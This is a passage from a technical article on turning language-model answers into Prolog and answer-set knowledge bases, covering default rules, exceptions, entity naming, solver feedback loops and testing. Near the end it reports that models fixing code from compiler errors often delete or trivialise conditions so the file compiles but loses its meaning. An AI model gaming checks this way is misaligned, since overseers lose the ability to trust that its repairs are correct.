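3. **Filter by form.** The program discards any rule whose conditions do not connect X to Y. The drug rule passes because the disease links the person to the drug. The program also removes rules with more than three conditions.
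4. **Let the model criticise the rule.** GPT-4 reads the English version, judges whether it is accurate according to common sense, and explains why. The prompt includes a bad rule as an example: a person can access a plant if they were born in the season when it blooms.
5. **Vary the wording.** The program creates variants by replacing the conclusion with something that follows from it, or a condition with something that leads to it.
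6. **Have people verify the result.** Three paid annotators judge whether the rule is clear and whether its conclusion follows. The rule stays only if all three approve.

Starting from the conclusion makes sense for an expert system too. Its builders usually know what users will ask, so they can elicit only the rules needed to answer those questions.

The filter by form kept 77.6% of the candidates, and GPT-4's criticism kept 80.4% of those. To test the criticism step, Wang and colleagues had people check 100 rules that were about to go through it, and only 42 were valid. GPT-4 removed 19 of the 58 invalid rules and 2 of the 42 valid ones, so 39 of the 79 rules it kept were invalid.

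The annotators' acceptance rates for the whole collection were similar:

| Subject of the rules | An example that Wang and colleagues give | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A person can access a show if it is broadcast in the region where they are | 37% |
| Possible actions | A person can drive a vehicle if they are over the minimum age for it | 48% |
| Needs | A person needs to take a drug if it treats a disease they have | 49% |
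| Interaction | One substance can submerge in another if it is denser | 53% |
| Location | A food originates from a region if a facility there processed it | 54% |

Some of the rejected rules may have been true but badly worded, since a single annotator could veto a rule for being unclear. But several of the examples in the table are doubtful. Coffee roasted in Hamburg doesn't originate from Hamburg, and a forty-year-old without a licence is old enough to drive but isn't allowed to. The driving rule was one of the two worked examples in the prompt for premises. It treats a necessary condition for driving as sufficient, so it may have encouraged GPT-4 to make the same mistake elsewhere.

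These rates are for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so we can't infer from them how many valid rules a 2026 model would produce.

### What the drug rule gets wrong

The trouble with the drug rule becomes clear once it has a patient to work on:

```
needs_to_take(Person, Drug) :- has_disease(Person, Disease), treats(Drug, Disease).
has_disease(ana, strep_throat).
allergic_to(ana, penicillins).
treats(penicillin_v, strep_throat).
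treats(amoxicillin, strep_throat).
treats(azithromycin, strep_throat).
```

The engine concludes that Ana needs penicillin V, amoxicillin and azithromycin. The first two could seriously harm her because both are penicillins. Even a patient with no allergies would not need all three.

These faults need different repairs. The allergy is an exception because the rule's conditions are met but its usual conclusion doesn't hold for this patient. The surplus of drugs arises for every patient whose disease has more than one treatment, so it is an error in the conclusion itself rather than an exception. The rule should conclude that the drug is a candidate for the patient, and leave the choice among candidates to another rule or to a physician.

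The prompt for premises told GPT-4 to avoid negative words such as "not" and "never", so it had little chance to add a condition like "unless the person is allergic to it". A reader asked about the rule in general will also tend to picture an ordinary patient and one suitable drug, and the rule sounds right for that patient.

### Prompting for exceptions

The simplest remedy is a second prompt for each rule. It could read:

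> Rule: a person needs to take a drug if it treats a disease they have. Does this hold always, usually or neither? Describe situations in which both conditions are true but the conclusion is false. If this happens in ordinary cases, correct the conclusion. Otherwise, state each exception as a condition, using the predicates listed below where possible.

The prompt gives no target number, because models tend to produce as many items as a prompt suggests, as Hu and colleagues found with triples. It also lists the predicates, so that an exception about allergies doesn't use a new name that matches nothing else in the knowledge base. *LOGicalThought* (2025) uses a related method to turn existing statements into logic. Its prompt has separate headings for facts, rules and exceptions, so that exceptions have their own section in the reply.

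Suppose that the model corrects the conclusion and returns three exceptions: the patient is allergic to the class of drugs, already takes something that interacts with the drug, or is pregnant and the drug is unsafe in pregnancy. The rule then becomes a default rule:

```
candidate_drug(Person, Drug) :-
    has_disease(Person, Disease), treats(Drug, Disease),
    \+ ruled_out(Person, Drug).

ruled_out(Person, Drug) :- allergic_to(Person, Class), belongs_to(Drug, Class).
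ruled_out(Person, Drug) :- takes(Person, Other), interacts(Drug, Other).
ruled_out(Person, Drug) :- pregnant(Person), unsafe_in_pregnancy(Drug).

belongs_to(penicillin_v, penicillins).
belongs_to(amoxicillin, penicillins).
belongs_to(azithromycin, macrolides).
```

The sign `\+` means that the engine cannot derive what follows. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) explains that such a rule generally means that one derives A if one can derive B and cannot derive C. For Ana, the engine derives that penicillin V treats her disease, but also that it belongs to a class she is allergic to, so it is not a candidate. Amoxicillin is excluded for the same reason. Nothing rules out azithromycin, so it is the only candidate.

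Rajasekharan and colleagues also write defaults this way, with one rule that a bird flies unless it is an abnormal bird and another that penguins are abnormal birds. A new exception needs only a new line, and the main rule stays as it is. *LOGicalThought* instead labels each rule and uses a separate line to give one rule priority over another, as in `\overrides(penguin_rule, bird_rule)`. This suits exceptions that have a conclusion of their own. A penguin rule lets the program conclude that penguins don't fly, whereas the `\+` version only prevents it from concluding that they do.

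An exception is itself a rule, with its own gaps. If the model had left out `belongs_to(amoxicillin, penicillins)`, the engine would have recommended amoxicillin to Ana despite her recorded allergy. The same would happen if nobody had recorded the allergy. In both cases, the missing information adds a recommendation. Where a wrong recommendation is dangerous, adding a condition such as `allergies_checked(Person)` would be safer, because the rule would then yield nothing until someone has asked the patient about allergies.

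The list of exceptions also has no natural end. The patient may have kidney disease, refuse treatment or live where no pharmacy stocks the drug. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. A practical answer is to decide in advance which exceptions the system will handle and to tell users which ones are left to them.

### "Usually" and "always"

People often state a default rule without saying that it has exceptions. They say "birds fly" even though penguins don't. If a model writes "antibiotics cure bacterial infections", the builder of a knowledge base has to find out whether the rule always holds or only usually does.

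Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how 28 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, reason with general statements that allow exceptions. One test combined a general statement with a particular case, such as "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". Asked whether one could reasonably infer that Chuck is cute, the models correctly answered yes 80.5% of the time. Asked whether this followed deductively, they answered yes about 75% of the time, although the correct answer was no because Chuck might be an exception. They also answered yes about 75% of the time when the statement was "All cats are cute", where yes is correct, so on average the word "all" made practically no difference to their answers. The average includes many small models, and the best ones did much better on ordinary default reasoning, with Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5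 Sonnet scoring 96% on the main set of problems.

Prompting the models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy. Among those that had scored above 75%, it fell by an average of 11 percentage points. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers of three models and found that some of these answers treated an exception as a counterexample to the general statement.

This kind of mistake could do damage when a model criticises its own rules. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that people can cook a food if their job requires a skill needed for cooking it. GPT-4 rejected the rule because cooking also takes knowledge of recipes and techniques. Wang and colleagues count this answer as wrong and describe GPT-4 as too inclined to demand every necessary condition, but the objection is fair if the rule is supposed to always hold. Some of their test questions asked whether a rule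 was "very likely to be true", while others asked whether the premise entailed the conclusion, and a default rule can meet only the first standard. A model's verdict is more useful if the model can choose between "always", "usually" and "wrong", and the knowledge base should record its choice.

### Results from newer models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show where models still make mistakes when writing rules, but they come from different tasks than ULogic's, so they are not updates to its acceptance rates.

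In *LLM+AL*, Ishay and Lee (2025) had o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, write rules for 30 puzzles. Most were variations on the missionaries and cannibals problem, in which a boat has to carry everyone across a river without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The model had to supply common-sense facts that the puzzles leave unstated, such as the fact that crossing the river changes where the boat is. It then revised its program in response to the engine's output.

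The finished programs still had 25 faults in their rules. Twelve rules were missing, eight misstated something in the puzzle, and five imposed restrictions that were not in the puzzle. Revision had reduced syntax errors in the declarations from 11 to 1, but missing rules only from 16 to 12. One of the misstated rules omitted an exception. The puzzle allows the cannibals to outnumber the missionaries while a particular strong missionary is rowing, but the program never allowed this.

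The high share of missing rules is a problem for any method that checks rules one by one, including ULogic's. Annotators can reject bad rules, but they don't see the rules that the model failed to write. Running cases with known answers is a better way to find these gaps, as MYCIN's builders did when they tried their system on new patients.

A model can also be prompted for examples before rules. *Collaborative Neural-Symbolic Rule Generation for Explainable Data-to-Text Systems* (Simonazzi and Dal Palù, June 2026) uses GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini Flash models to write grammar rules in Prolog through three prompts. In response to the first, the models write example sentences, such as one about studying English for five years and one about living in a city since 2010. They then describe the pattern behind the examples, which is "for" with durations and "since" with starting points, and finally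 turn that pattern into rules with conditions. A human reviewer can compare the rules with the examples. Simonazzi and Dal Palù report that the models occasionally proposed inconsistent or overly general rules, which they rely on the reviewer to remove.

Haurel goes further in *Extracting problem-solving knowledge from LLMs with reasoning abilities* and has the model state its rules while it solves a case. This resembles Feigenbaum's advice to question experts about particular cases, since experts can't list everything they know. In the first trial, in 2025, four small open models (up to 8 billion parameters) each attempted the same medical problem ten times. Their average scores for correct Prolog syntax ranged from 0 to 0.36 out of 1, and the trial did not assess whether the rules made medical sense. The results provide little evidence about larger models.

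### Exceptions that fit only the known cases

*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) is the most systematic recent test of exceptions. Each of its 600 problems gives a model a default rule and several small "worlds" of 9 to 12 objects, where some objects break the rule. The model has to write one formula that describes the exceptional objects in all the worlds. In the drug example, the model would see records from several clinics where some patients did not receive the usual drug, and would have to find one description of those patients that worked for every clinic. A program called a solver then checks the formula exactly, first on the worlds the model saw and then on five new ones from the same source.

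| Model | Valid on the worlds shown | Valid on new worlds | Average size of a valid formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 19.0% | 6.9 |

The size is the number of symbols in the formula. Batzoglou ran the tests between January and March 2026, so stronger models have appeared since. The gap between 2024's GPT-4o and the models of early 2026 shows how quickly this ability has improved.

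A model could pass the validity check by calling every object exceptional, so Batzoglou also compared the number of exceptions with the smallest number possible. GPT-5.4 came closest to this minimum, with 0.42 unnecessary exceptions per world, while the first four models in the table had between 1.05 and 1.55. But it used very long formulas that picked out individual objects in the worlds it had seen, and about three-quarters of its answers failed on new worlds.

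The problems use abstract letters instead of real subjects, so they don't test a model's recall of the exceptions to a medical rule. They are relevant when a builder prompts the model to add exceptions until every test case comes out right. A long list of narrow exceptions may pass all of those cases and fail with the next patient. It is therefore worth holding some cases back and being suspicious of an exception that applies to only one case.

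### Chains of rules

Wang and colleagues built 6,680 of ULogic's rules from simpler ones. Their program finds a rule whose conclusion matches a condition of another rule, then replaces that condition with the first rule's conditions. It can repeat this up to three times. They argue that the results need no separate checking because combining correct rules always gives a correct rule, although they did check the 1,104 rules they used to test models.

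The argument holds for strict rules because they have no exceptions. For example, if everyone born in a town was born in the surrounding county, and everyone born in the county was born in the surrounding country, then everyone born in the town was born in the country.

Default rules behave differently because combining them can hide their exceptions. Suppose the knowledge base also says that a person has strep throat if they test positive for the bacterium. This is a reasonable default, but some people carry the bacterium harmlessly and have a sore throat from a virus. Combining this rule with the original drug rule gives a new rule that a person who tests positive needs to take penicillin. The new rule has the exceptions of both, including carriers and patients with allergies, but it no longer includes the condition that the person has the disease. Someone who checks only the combined rule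 may therefore not think of carriers.

A chain of defaults can even be wrong for everyone it applies to. Kirkpatrick and Sterken use the example that college students are adults and adults are employed, though college students are not employed. In a town with 1,000 adults, 950 might have jobs while the other 50 are students without jobs. The employment rate would be 95% among all adults but zero among students, so the chain would give the wrong answer for every student. Chaining defaults is still often sensible, as when one concludes that sparrows fly because sparrows are birds and birds fly. The conclusion is a good guess until more specific information contradicts it.

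To see how errors accumulate in less extreme cases, suppose that a conclusion depends on four default rules in a row. Suppose also that each rule holds in 95% of the cases that reach it, whichever cases those are. This is the independence assumption. The probability that all four hold is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.815

In nearly one case in five, at least one step fails. The conclusion may still happen to be true in some of those cases, but the chain no longer supports it. Longer chains and weaker rules quickly become unreliable:

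| Each rule holds in | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of cases | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| 95% of cases | 90% | 81% | 60% |
| 80% of cases | 64% | 41% | 11% |

For a four-step chain to hold in 95% of cases, each rule would have to hold in 98.7%.

The exceptions to different rules are rarely exactly independent. The whole chain holds in up to 95% of cases if the same unusual patients are exceptions to all four rules, but in only 80% if each rule has different exceptions. Both limits assume that all four percentages refer to the same set of cases. If they don't, the result can be much worse, as in the student example.

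The same arithmetic applies to rules that are simply false, if they are scattered at random through the knowledge base. Even at ULogic's best acceptance rate of 54%, four unchecked rules would all be acceptable only about 8% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found that both people and models judged rules less accurately as the rules became longer. They attribute this to the difficulty of following several steps at once. Another possible reason is that the longer rules were true less often, so some answers marked wrong were reasonable objections.

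An expert system does not need to store composed rules, because the engine combines simple rules when a question requires it. Each simple rule keeps its own exceptions, and the proof trace lists every step. The builder can test a long chain by prompting the model directly about whether the first term implies the last, for instance whether college students are usually employed. If the answer contradicts the chain, the knowledge base needs a more specific rule that overrides the chain's conclusion.

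## Turning the answers into a program that runs

An engine can combine two statements only if they use the same name for the thing they share. A model that answers hundreds of separate prompts does not use names consistently, so assembling a program starts with making them match.

### Two names for one thing, one name for two

Suppose that two replies contained the first two lines below, and that a rule connects them:

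```
flows_through(elbe_river, dresden).
navigable(river_elbe).
reachable_by_ship(City) :- flows_through(River, City), navigable(River).
```

Ships reach Dresden along the Elbe, but the query `?- reachable_by_ship(dresden).` returns `false`. The engine finds the first fact, sets `River` to `elbe_river` and looks for `navigable(elbe_river)`, which is not in the file. Prolog gives no error because both spellings are valid names, and it would return the same `false` for a city with no river. SWI-Prolog does report an error when a query reaches a predicate that the program never defines, so it would catch a typing error such as `navigabel` in the rule. It can't check the names of things such as `elbe_river` this way, because Prolog programs don't declare them.

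The opposite fault produces a wrong answer instead of a missing one:

```
city(munich).
dates_from(munich, 2005).
new_city(City) :- city(City), dates_from(City, Year), Year > 1950.
```

The date belongs to Steven Spielberg's film *Munich*. The engine uses the same symbol, `munich`, for the film and the city, so it derives that a medieval city is new. A checker who reads the lines separately may approve both facts, since each is true of something called Munich.

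A narrow topic reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When Hu and colleagues crawled a language model's knowledge of ancient Babylon, identifying things by name alone mixed up Paris the city with Paris the Trojan prince, and the Greek Philadelphia with the American one. It was far more common for one thing to have several names. In the version of the crawl that worked out which names belonged to which entity, 883 entities had 4,670 names between them.

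### Disambiguation during the crawl

GPTKB 2.0, which Hu and colleagues presented in August 2026, gives each entity a number, a label, a one-sentence description and a list of alternative names. The city of Munich is E21335, with München as an alternative name, and the film is E854833. Whenever the crawl produces a new object that is a named entity, the program decides which number it belongs to:

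1. It retrieves the five entities in the knowledge base whose labels are most similar to the new name.
2. It shows the model the new name, the triple it came from, and the labels and descriptions of the five candidates. The model picks one, answers that none fits, or answers that it is unsure.
3. If the model picks a candidate, the program links the triple to that entity and adds the new name to its list.
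4. If none fits, the model writes a description of the new entity, using the triple as context.
5. The program compares this description with those of entities that have exactly the same label, and the model chooses again. If there is still no match, the program creates a new entity.

For instance, one triple gives *Munich* as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. If the knowledge base contains only the city, the model can use the city's description to recognize that the work is a different entity. Step 5 handles labels such as "Faculty of Law", which 309 entities share, because a list of five candidates will often leave out the right one. In a trial without step 5, the program wrongly merged 5 of 100 new entities into existing ones. It also left duplicates in the knowledge base for 22 of another 100 entities.

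The sorting has to happen during the crawl because it affects the next prompt. A prompt about "Munich" could return facts about either Munich, so the program includes the description. Sorting during the crawl makes it hard to process many names at once. If "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" both arrive before either is in the knowledge base, the program can't match one to the other and creates two entries for the same city. To prevent this, it groups similar names and processes the earliest one first, holding the others until that one has a number.

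Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases of each kind of decision by hand:

| Decision about entities | Correct |
|---|---|
| Merged two mentions with the same name | 98% |
| Merged two mentions with different names | 91% |
| Kept apart two entities with the same name | 100% |
| Left no duplicate under another name | 95% |

The last figure may be slightly too high, because the checkers looked for duplicates only among the 20 most similar labels. One of the false merges combined Eleonora Gonzaga, the mother of a duke of Urbino, with an empress of the same name who lived a century later. For an expert system, a false merge is usually worse than a duplicate, because the engine can draw conclusions from facts about two different people. With a duplicate, the rules miss some facts.

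The procedure reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. The eurozone has 21 members, but a baseline that identified entities by name listed 365, and GPTKB 2.0 lists 30. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) attribute the excess to the difficulty of distinguishing countries from their governments. The project's website shows the candidates considered for each decision.

With a few hundred concepts, it is easier to settle the names before writing any rules. Ishay, Yang and Lee (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Answer Set Programs*, had GPT-3 list the things in a logic puzzle by category, then propose predicates, then write rules. Each later prompt included the lists from the earlier steps. GPT-3 did not reliably follow an instruction to write names in lowercase with underscores, so they had it reformat the list in a separate step. That step also turns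 "9 inches" into the number 9, which a rule can use in arithmetic.

### One predicate for each relation

Predicates need the same treatment. To merge the 788,000 relation names in the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues used a program that sorted them by frequency and compared each one with all the more frequent ones. It merged a name into the most similar of these if their similarity in meaning, on a scale up to 1, exceeded a threshold:

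threshold = 1.4 × log(frequency of the name) / log(frequency of the commonest name)

The program raised thresholds below 0.75 to 0.75 and lowered those above 0.95 to 0.95. If the most common name occurred a million times, a name that occurred 10,000 times would need a similarity of 0.93 to be merged, and one that occurred ten times would need only 0.75. Rare names were therefore easier to merge, but the program still removed only 28% of the names.

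Merging predicates by similarity is also risky. `parent_of` and `child_of` are close in meaning but take their arguments in opposite orders, so a program that merged them would record children as the parents of their own parents. A fixed vocabulary should specify the argument order, as in `written_by(Work, Person)`.

GPTKB 2.0 sorts out relations during the crawl too, with 89% of merges and 91% of splits correct, and it still has 207,633 of them. Hu and colleagues found that many of these are not duplicates. The model had packed a third item into the name, as in `distanceToDresden`, which links Chemnitz to 75 km. A triple has no room for the third item, but a Prolog predicate does:

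```
distance_km(chemnitz, dresden, 75).
```

One rule about distances can then cover every pair of towns.

### When a missing fact becomes a false conclusion

Consistent names let the engine find every fact in the file, but it also draws conclusions from missing facts. The `\+` operator treats a statement as false when the engine can't prove it, which is called *negation as failure*. This closed-world assumption is justified only if every true statement on the subject is in the knowledge base or follows from it. An elicited knowledge base rarely meets this condition, unlike a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run.

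Here is a small file about currencies:

```
eu_member(croatia).
eu_member(bulgaria).
eu_member(sweden).
uses_euro(croatia).
own_currency(Country) :- eu_member(Country), \+ uses_euro(Country).
```

Prolog returns Bulgaria and Sweden when queried for countries that have their own currency. Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, but a model trained on older text would probably omit that fact. The error comes entirely from this omission. Every fact in the file is true and the rule is sensible, so somebody who checked the file line by line would find nothing wrong.

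The order of the conditions matters as well. Suppose the model had written the rule like this:

```
own_currency(Country) :- \+ uses_euro(Country), eu_member(Country).
```

The query `?- own_currency(X).` now returns `false`. The engine reaches `\+ uses_euro(Country)` before `Country` has a value, so it checks whether any country uses the euro. Croatia does, so the rule fails. The fault is easy to miss because `?- own_currency(sweden).` still works.

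Answer set programming, a relative of Prolog, offers a way to keep "false" and "not recorded" apart. It writes negation as failure as `not`, and it also has *strong negation*, written as a minus sign, which means that the knowledge base positively establishes that a statement is false. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, accordingly distinguish three cases: a statement is true if the program derives it, false if the program derives its strong negation, and unknown otherwise. The currency rule becomes:

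```
-uses_euro(sweden).
own_currency(Country) :- eu_member(Country), -uses_euro(Country).
```

The program now derives that Sweden has its own currency and leaves Bulgaria open. The price is that somebody has to supply the negative facts. Where a person has checked that a list is complete, one extra rule can supply them all:

```
-uses_euro(Country) :- eu_member(Country), not uses_euro(Country).
```

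This applies the closed-world assumption to the euro and to nothing else in the file.

### Choosing a logic language

Prolog suits an expert system because it works backwards from a user's question and leaves a proof trace. But rules that look harmless can make it run forever. A language model might well write `borders(X, Y) :- borders(Y, X).` to express that borders work in both directions. If the facts don't list Poland and Spain as bordering in either order, asking whether they border each other makes Prolog swap the two countries endlessly.

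Datalog, a simpler related language, uses forward chaining instead. It stops when the rules yield no new facts, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization*. Basic Datalog always finishes because it can only recombine names already in the program.

Answer set programming also handles the border rule, and it can represent alternatives. Suppose that a patient should receive one of two antibiotics:

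```
give(azithromycin) :- not give(clindamycin).
give(clindamycin) :- not give(azithromycin).
```

Prolog would loop forever here. An answer set solver such as clingo instead looks for *answer sets*, which are self-supporting sets of conclusions. To test a candidate set, one deletes every rule with a `not` condition that the set contradicts, removes the `not` conditions from the remaining rules, and derives what follows. The candidate is an answer set if the derived conclusions match it exactly. If it contains only azithromycin, the second rule is deleted and the first becomes a fact, so azithromycin follows and the candidate passes. If it contains both drugs, both rules are deleted and nothing follows, so it fails. If it is empty, both rules become facts and both drugs follow, so it fails too. The program has two answer sets, one for each drug. A user can then ask which conclusions hold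 in all answer sets or in at least one.

SMT solvers, a type of constraint solver, look for values that satisfy a set of logical and numerical conditions, for example to build a timetable without clashes. Web ontology languages, the best known of which is OWL, describe classes and relations, for example that every antibiotic is a drug and that no drug is a person. A reasoning program can then detect contradictions. OWL makes the open-world assumption, so it treats anything the knowledge base doesn't settle as unknown.

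| Language | Suited to | A missing fact counts as | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolog | Answering one question with a proof trace | False | Can run forever, and the order of conditions matters |
| Answer set programming | Default rules, exceptions and alternatives | False with `not`, otherwise unknown | Slow when rules combine many things |
| SMT constraint solver | Numbers, schedules and puzzles | Unknown | No direct way to write default rules |
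| OWL | Class hierarchies and finding contradictions | Unknown | No default rules |

SMT solvers and OWL use *monotonic* logic, in which new information can add conclusions but never remove one. This is a serious drawback for an expert system, because a default rule has to withdraw its conclusion when an exception turns up. A programmer can list every exception inside the rule, but then the solver also needs information that rules out every one.

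*LLMs as ASP Programmers*, from April 2026, compared answer set programs and SMT programs that five language models wrote for the same problems. On questions about what follows in every case from default rules with exceptions, the answer set programs were right 92.9% of the time and the SMT programs 35.8%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The SMT programs returned "unknown" for 94.5% of these questions. On large logic-grid puzzles, which have no defaults, the SMT programs did better, with 84.0% right compared with 75.2%. The paper attributes this mainly to the larger amount of SMT code in the models' training data.

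How familiar a notation is to the model may therefore matter as well as what the language can express. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, had seven models translate short reasoning problems into four notations:

| Notation | Average over all models | Llama 8B | DeepSeek-R1 with a long output limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyke (if-then rules) | 45.8% | 20.8% | 77.3% |
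| Answer set programming | 53.9% | 6.8% | 88.8% |
| First-order logic, in the format of a Python library | 60.4% | 54.9% | 80.3% |
| First-order logic, in textbook style | 65.3% | 52.0% | 85.5% |

First-order logic, which has "for all", "there exists" and "or", did best on average, but much of its lead came from the small models. For DeepSeek-R1, the strongest reasoning model in the comparison, answer set programming did slightly better. Beiser and colleagues left Pyke and answer set programming out of a third set of problems because standard logic programming effectively can't encode some of the concepts in those problems. With current models, it seems reasonable to choose the language to suit the rules. For a file full of default rules, that means Prolog or answer set programming.

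### Errors in generated programs

A model that knows a language well still makes mistakes in it, and many of them produce no error message. Kaur, McPheat and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds*, sorted the faults in answer set programs by what clingo returned. The programs came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and were supposed to solve puzzles about the positions of lettered points. Each puzzle has one right answer, such as "top-right". The five kinds of error, from most to least common, were:

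| What clingo returned | A cause that Kaur and colleagues give |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Typing errors in rules, or ordinary English in place of code |
| One answer set without an answer | At least one wrong fact, which breaks the chain of positions |
| One answer set with several answers | A rule that turns "down-left" into "down-right" as well |
| One answer set with one wrong answer | `top("U","N")` for "above and to the right" |
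| Several answer sets | Two facts on one line with a comma between them |

Commas are easy to misuse in clingo because they mean "and" in the conditions of a rule but "or" between two statements on a line of their own. The model wrote `right("F","X"), down("F","X").` to state that F is to the right of X and below it. Clingo treated the line as a choice between the two statements and produced an answer set for each.

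In the first group, clingo can often point to the faulty line. Programs in the other four groups run normally. In three of those groups, an unexpected number of answers reveals the error, provided that somebody knows there should be exactly one. In the fourth, the program gives a single wrong answer that looks just like a right one. In expert systems, even the number of answers often doesn't help, because a question such as which drugs are candidates for a patient can correctly have none, one or several answers.

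*NeuroProlog* (2026) uses a similar list of errors for Prolog. SWI-Prolog reports four of the five classes: syntax errors, arithmetic on something that isn't a number, impossible operations such as division by zero, and variables used before they have a value. In the fifth class, the program runs but returns the wrong answer, which the system can detect only by comparing it with a known correct answer.

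### Returning the solver's messages to the model

Since the engine can describe some of these faults, a program can pass its messages back to the model and request a correction. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* tested such a loop:

1. The model receives a problem in English, general instructions and a short guide to clingo's language, and writes a program.
2. Clingo runs the program, with a limit of 80 seconds.
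3. The model receives its own program again, together with clingo's output, which may be an error message or an answer set.
4. The model either rewrites the program or accepts the result. It may revise up to ten times.

One of the paper's examples is a puzzle about six houses, each with a different building type, nationality, occupation and so on. The first program assigned every building type to exactly one house, and a comment in the code described this as a one-to-one match. But no rule prevented one house from receiving several types. The syntax was valid, so Clingo ran the program without errors and made house 3 a loft, an apartment, a studio and a cabin at once. A person or a model can identify the missing rule from that output.

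The tests covered logic grids, unusual sudokus, planning problems and default reasoning, with five models from 2024 and 2025. When the models answered directly, without writing programs, they were right 51.3% of the time. Their first programs were right 54.6% of the time, and the loop raised this to 78.0% with an average of 2.18 revisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 83.7% to 93.9% and OpenAI's o4-mini from 36.6% to 82.3%. DeepSeek V3, the only one of the five that isn't a reasoning model, reached 45.0%. Revision can also lower accuracy, as it did on one set of default-reasoning questions, where Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.5% to 93.8%.

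A count of the faulty programs that the four reasoning models wrote for the grids and sudokus shows which errors the loop removes:

| Fault in the final program | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 360 | 18 |
| Ran out of time | 17 | 9 |
| Ran, but gave a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |
| Contradicted itself, so it had no solution | 116 | 104 |

Syntax errors nearly vanished, while the number of other faults hardly changed. Some programs with syntax errors also had other mistakes, which appeared only once the programs ran, and these probably offset the mistakes of meaning that the models had fixed. Contradictory programs are especially hard to repair because clingo reports only that no solution exists, not which rules conflict.

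The models themselves also decided when a program was finished, and some of the results they accepted were incorrect: 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12% for o4-mini and 37% for DeepSeek V3. A model accepting a program is therefore weak evidence that the program is right, particularly if the model is weak at programming.

The guide in step 1 worked better when it was short. On the four benchmarks used for this comparison, accuracy was 61.4% without a guide, 70.0% with a summary of clingo's manual that ran to about 22,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 73.1% with a version one-eighth as long. On the largest grids, the long guide reduced syntax errors from 84 to 41, but the reasoning models left out more constraints, 66 instead of 46. With the short guide, there were 16 syntax errors and 32 missing constraints. For a project that generates many files in one language, writing two or three pages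 on the language's common constructions would be an easy improvement.

Loops like this are now common. *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (2025) also uses the solver to produce training data, and *SemOPT* (2026) applies a loop to mathematical models of planning problems. In *SemOPT*, 33% to 47% of the candidate programs failed to run at first, depending on the problem set. Returning the error messages repaired 64% to 82% of these.

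A model can clear an error message by deleting the statement that caused it. *Sage* (2026), which has models write mathematical statements in the proof language Lean, notes that a model whose only feedback is the compiler's often deletes conditions or makes them trivial. The result compiles but no longer means what it should. In the drug rule, a typo in `\+ ruled_out(Person, Drug)` could prevent the file from loading. If the model deleted that condition, the file would load, but the engine would recommend penicillin to Ana despite her allergy. *Sage* adds a second model that compares each draft with the original statement, so the correcting model receives criticism of the meaning as well as the compiler's errors. A simpler precaution is to have a person review every repair that removes a condition.

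When the correct answers are known, the model can fix errors in a program's meaning more directly. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) uses one prompt for syntax errors and another for programs that run but give the wrong answer. The first contains the solver's error message, and the second contains both the wrong answer and the correct one.

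For an elicited knowledge base, somebody has to collect those correct answers. A model can check clingo's output against a puzzle's text, which contains everything needed to judge the solution, but it has no such text for facts it supplied from memory. The loop can still repair a broken rule about eurozone members, but the engine's messages won't show that Bulgaria is missing.

### Three tests for a finished file

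When builders of such systems report that a program "works", they may mean that the file loads, that its queries return answers, or that the answers are right. Beiser and colleagues separate loading from correctness by measuring the share of programs that run and, among those, the share that give the right answer. Multiplying the two gives the overall accuracy. If 90% of programs run and 80% of those give the right answer, the overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

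The execution test by Garrido-Merchán and Puente mainly covers loading. The 25 files came from GPT-4.1 and covered topics from Jane Austen to the Space Race. The researchers ignored warnings about facts with the same predicate being scattered through the file, which are harmless. Their only query for each file was:

```
?- concept(X), !.
```

The `!` tells Prolog to stop after the first concept it finds. Garrido-Merchán and Puente take the 25 successful runs as evidence that the procedure is robust. The runs are good evidence that GPT-4.1's replies convert cleanly into Prolog. But a file needs only one line such as `concept(plato).` to pass the test, so it would pass even if every other fact were false or the same river appeared as both `elbe_river` and `river_elbe`.

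Each rule needs at least one test query about a case where it should return an answer. If the result is empty, running the rule's conditions one at a time usually reveals the cause. For the Dresden rule, `?- flows_through(River, dresden).` returns `elbe_river` and `?- navigable(River).` returns `river_elbe`, so the facts use two names for the same river. Xu and colleagues' system automates this for Datalog. It runs parts of a rule separately, finds the condition that yields no results and reports it to the model.

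To test whether the answers are right, the builder needs cases that a specialist has already decided, including some where a rule must not apply. A file missing the exception for allergies would still give correct answers for every patient without an allergy. It would fail only on a case like Ana's, where the engine should return azithromycin and leave out amoxicillin.

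## Measuring how much of the knowledge base is correct

A specialist can decide a few dozen test cases but can't look up every fact in a file with thousands of lines. Builders therefore check a sample to estimate the file's precision, the share of its statements that are true. If 190 of 200 sampled facts are true, the estimate is 95%. Missing facts don't affect precision, but they lower *recall*, the share of the relevant true facts that the file contains. A file whose only statement is a true fact about Plato has a precision of 100% and a recall close to zero.

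### 250 lines about famous subjects

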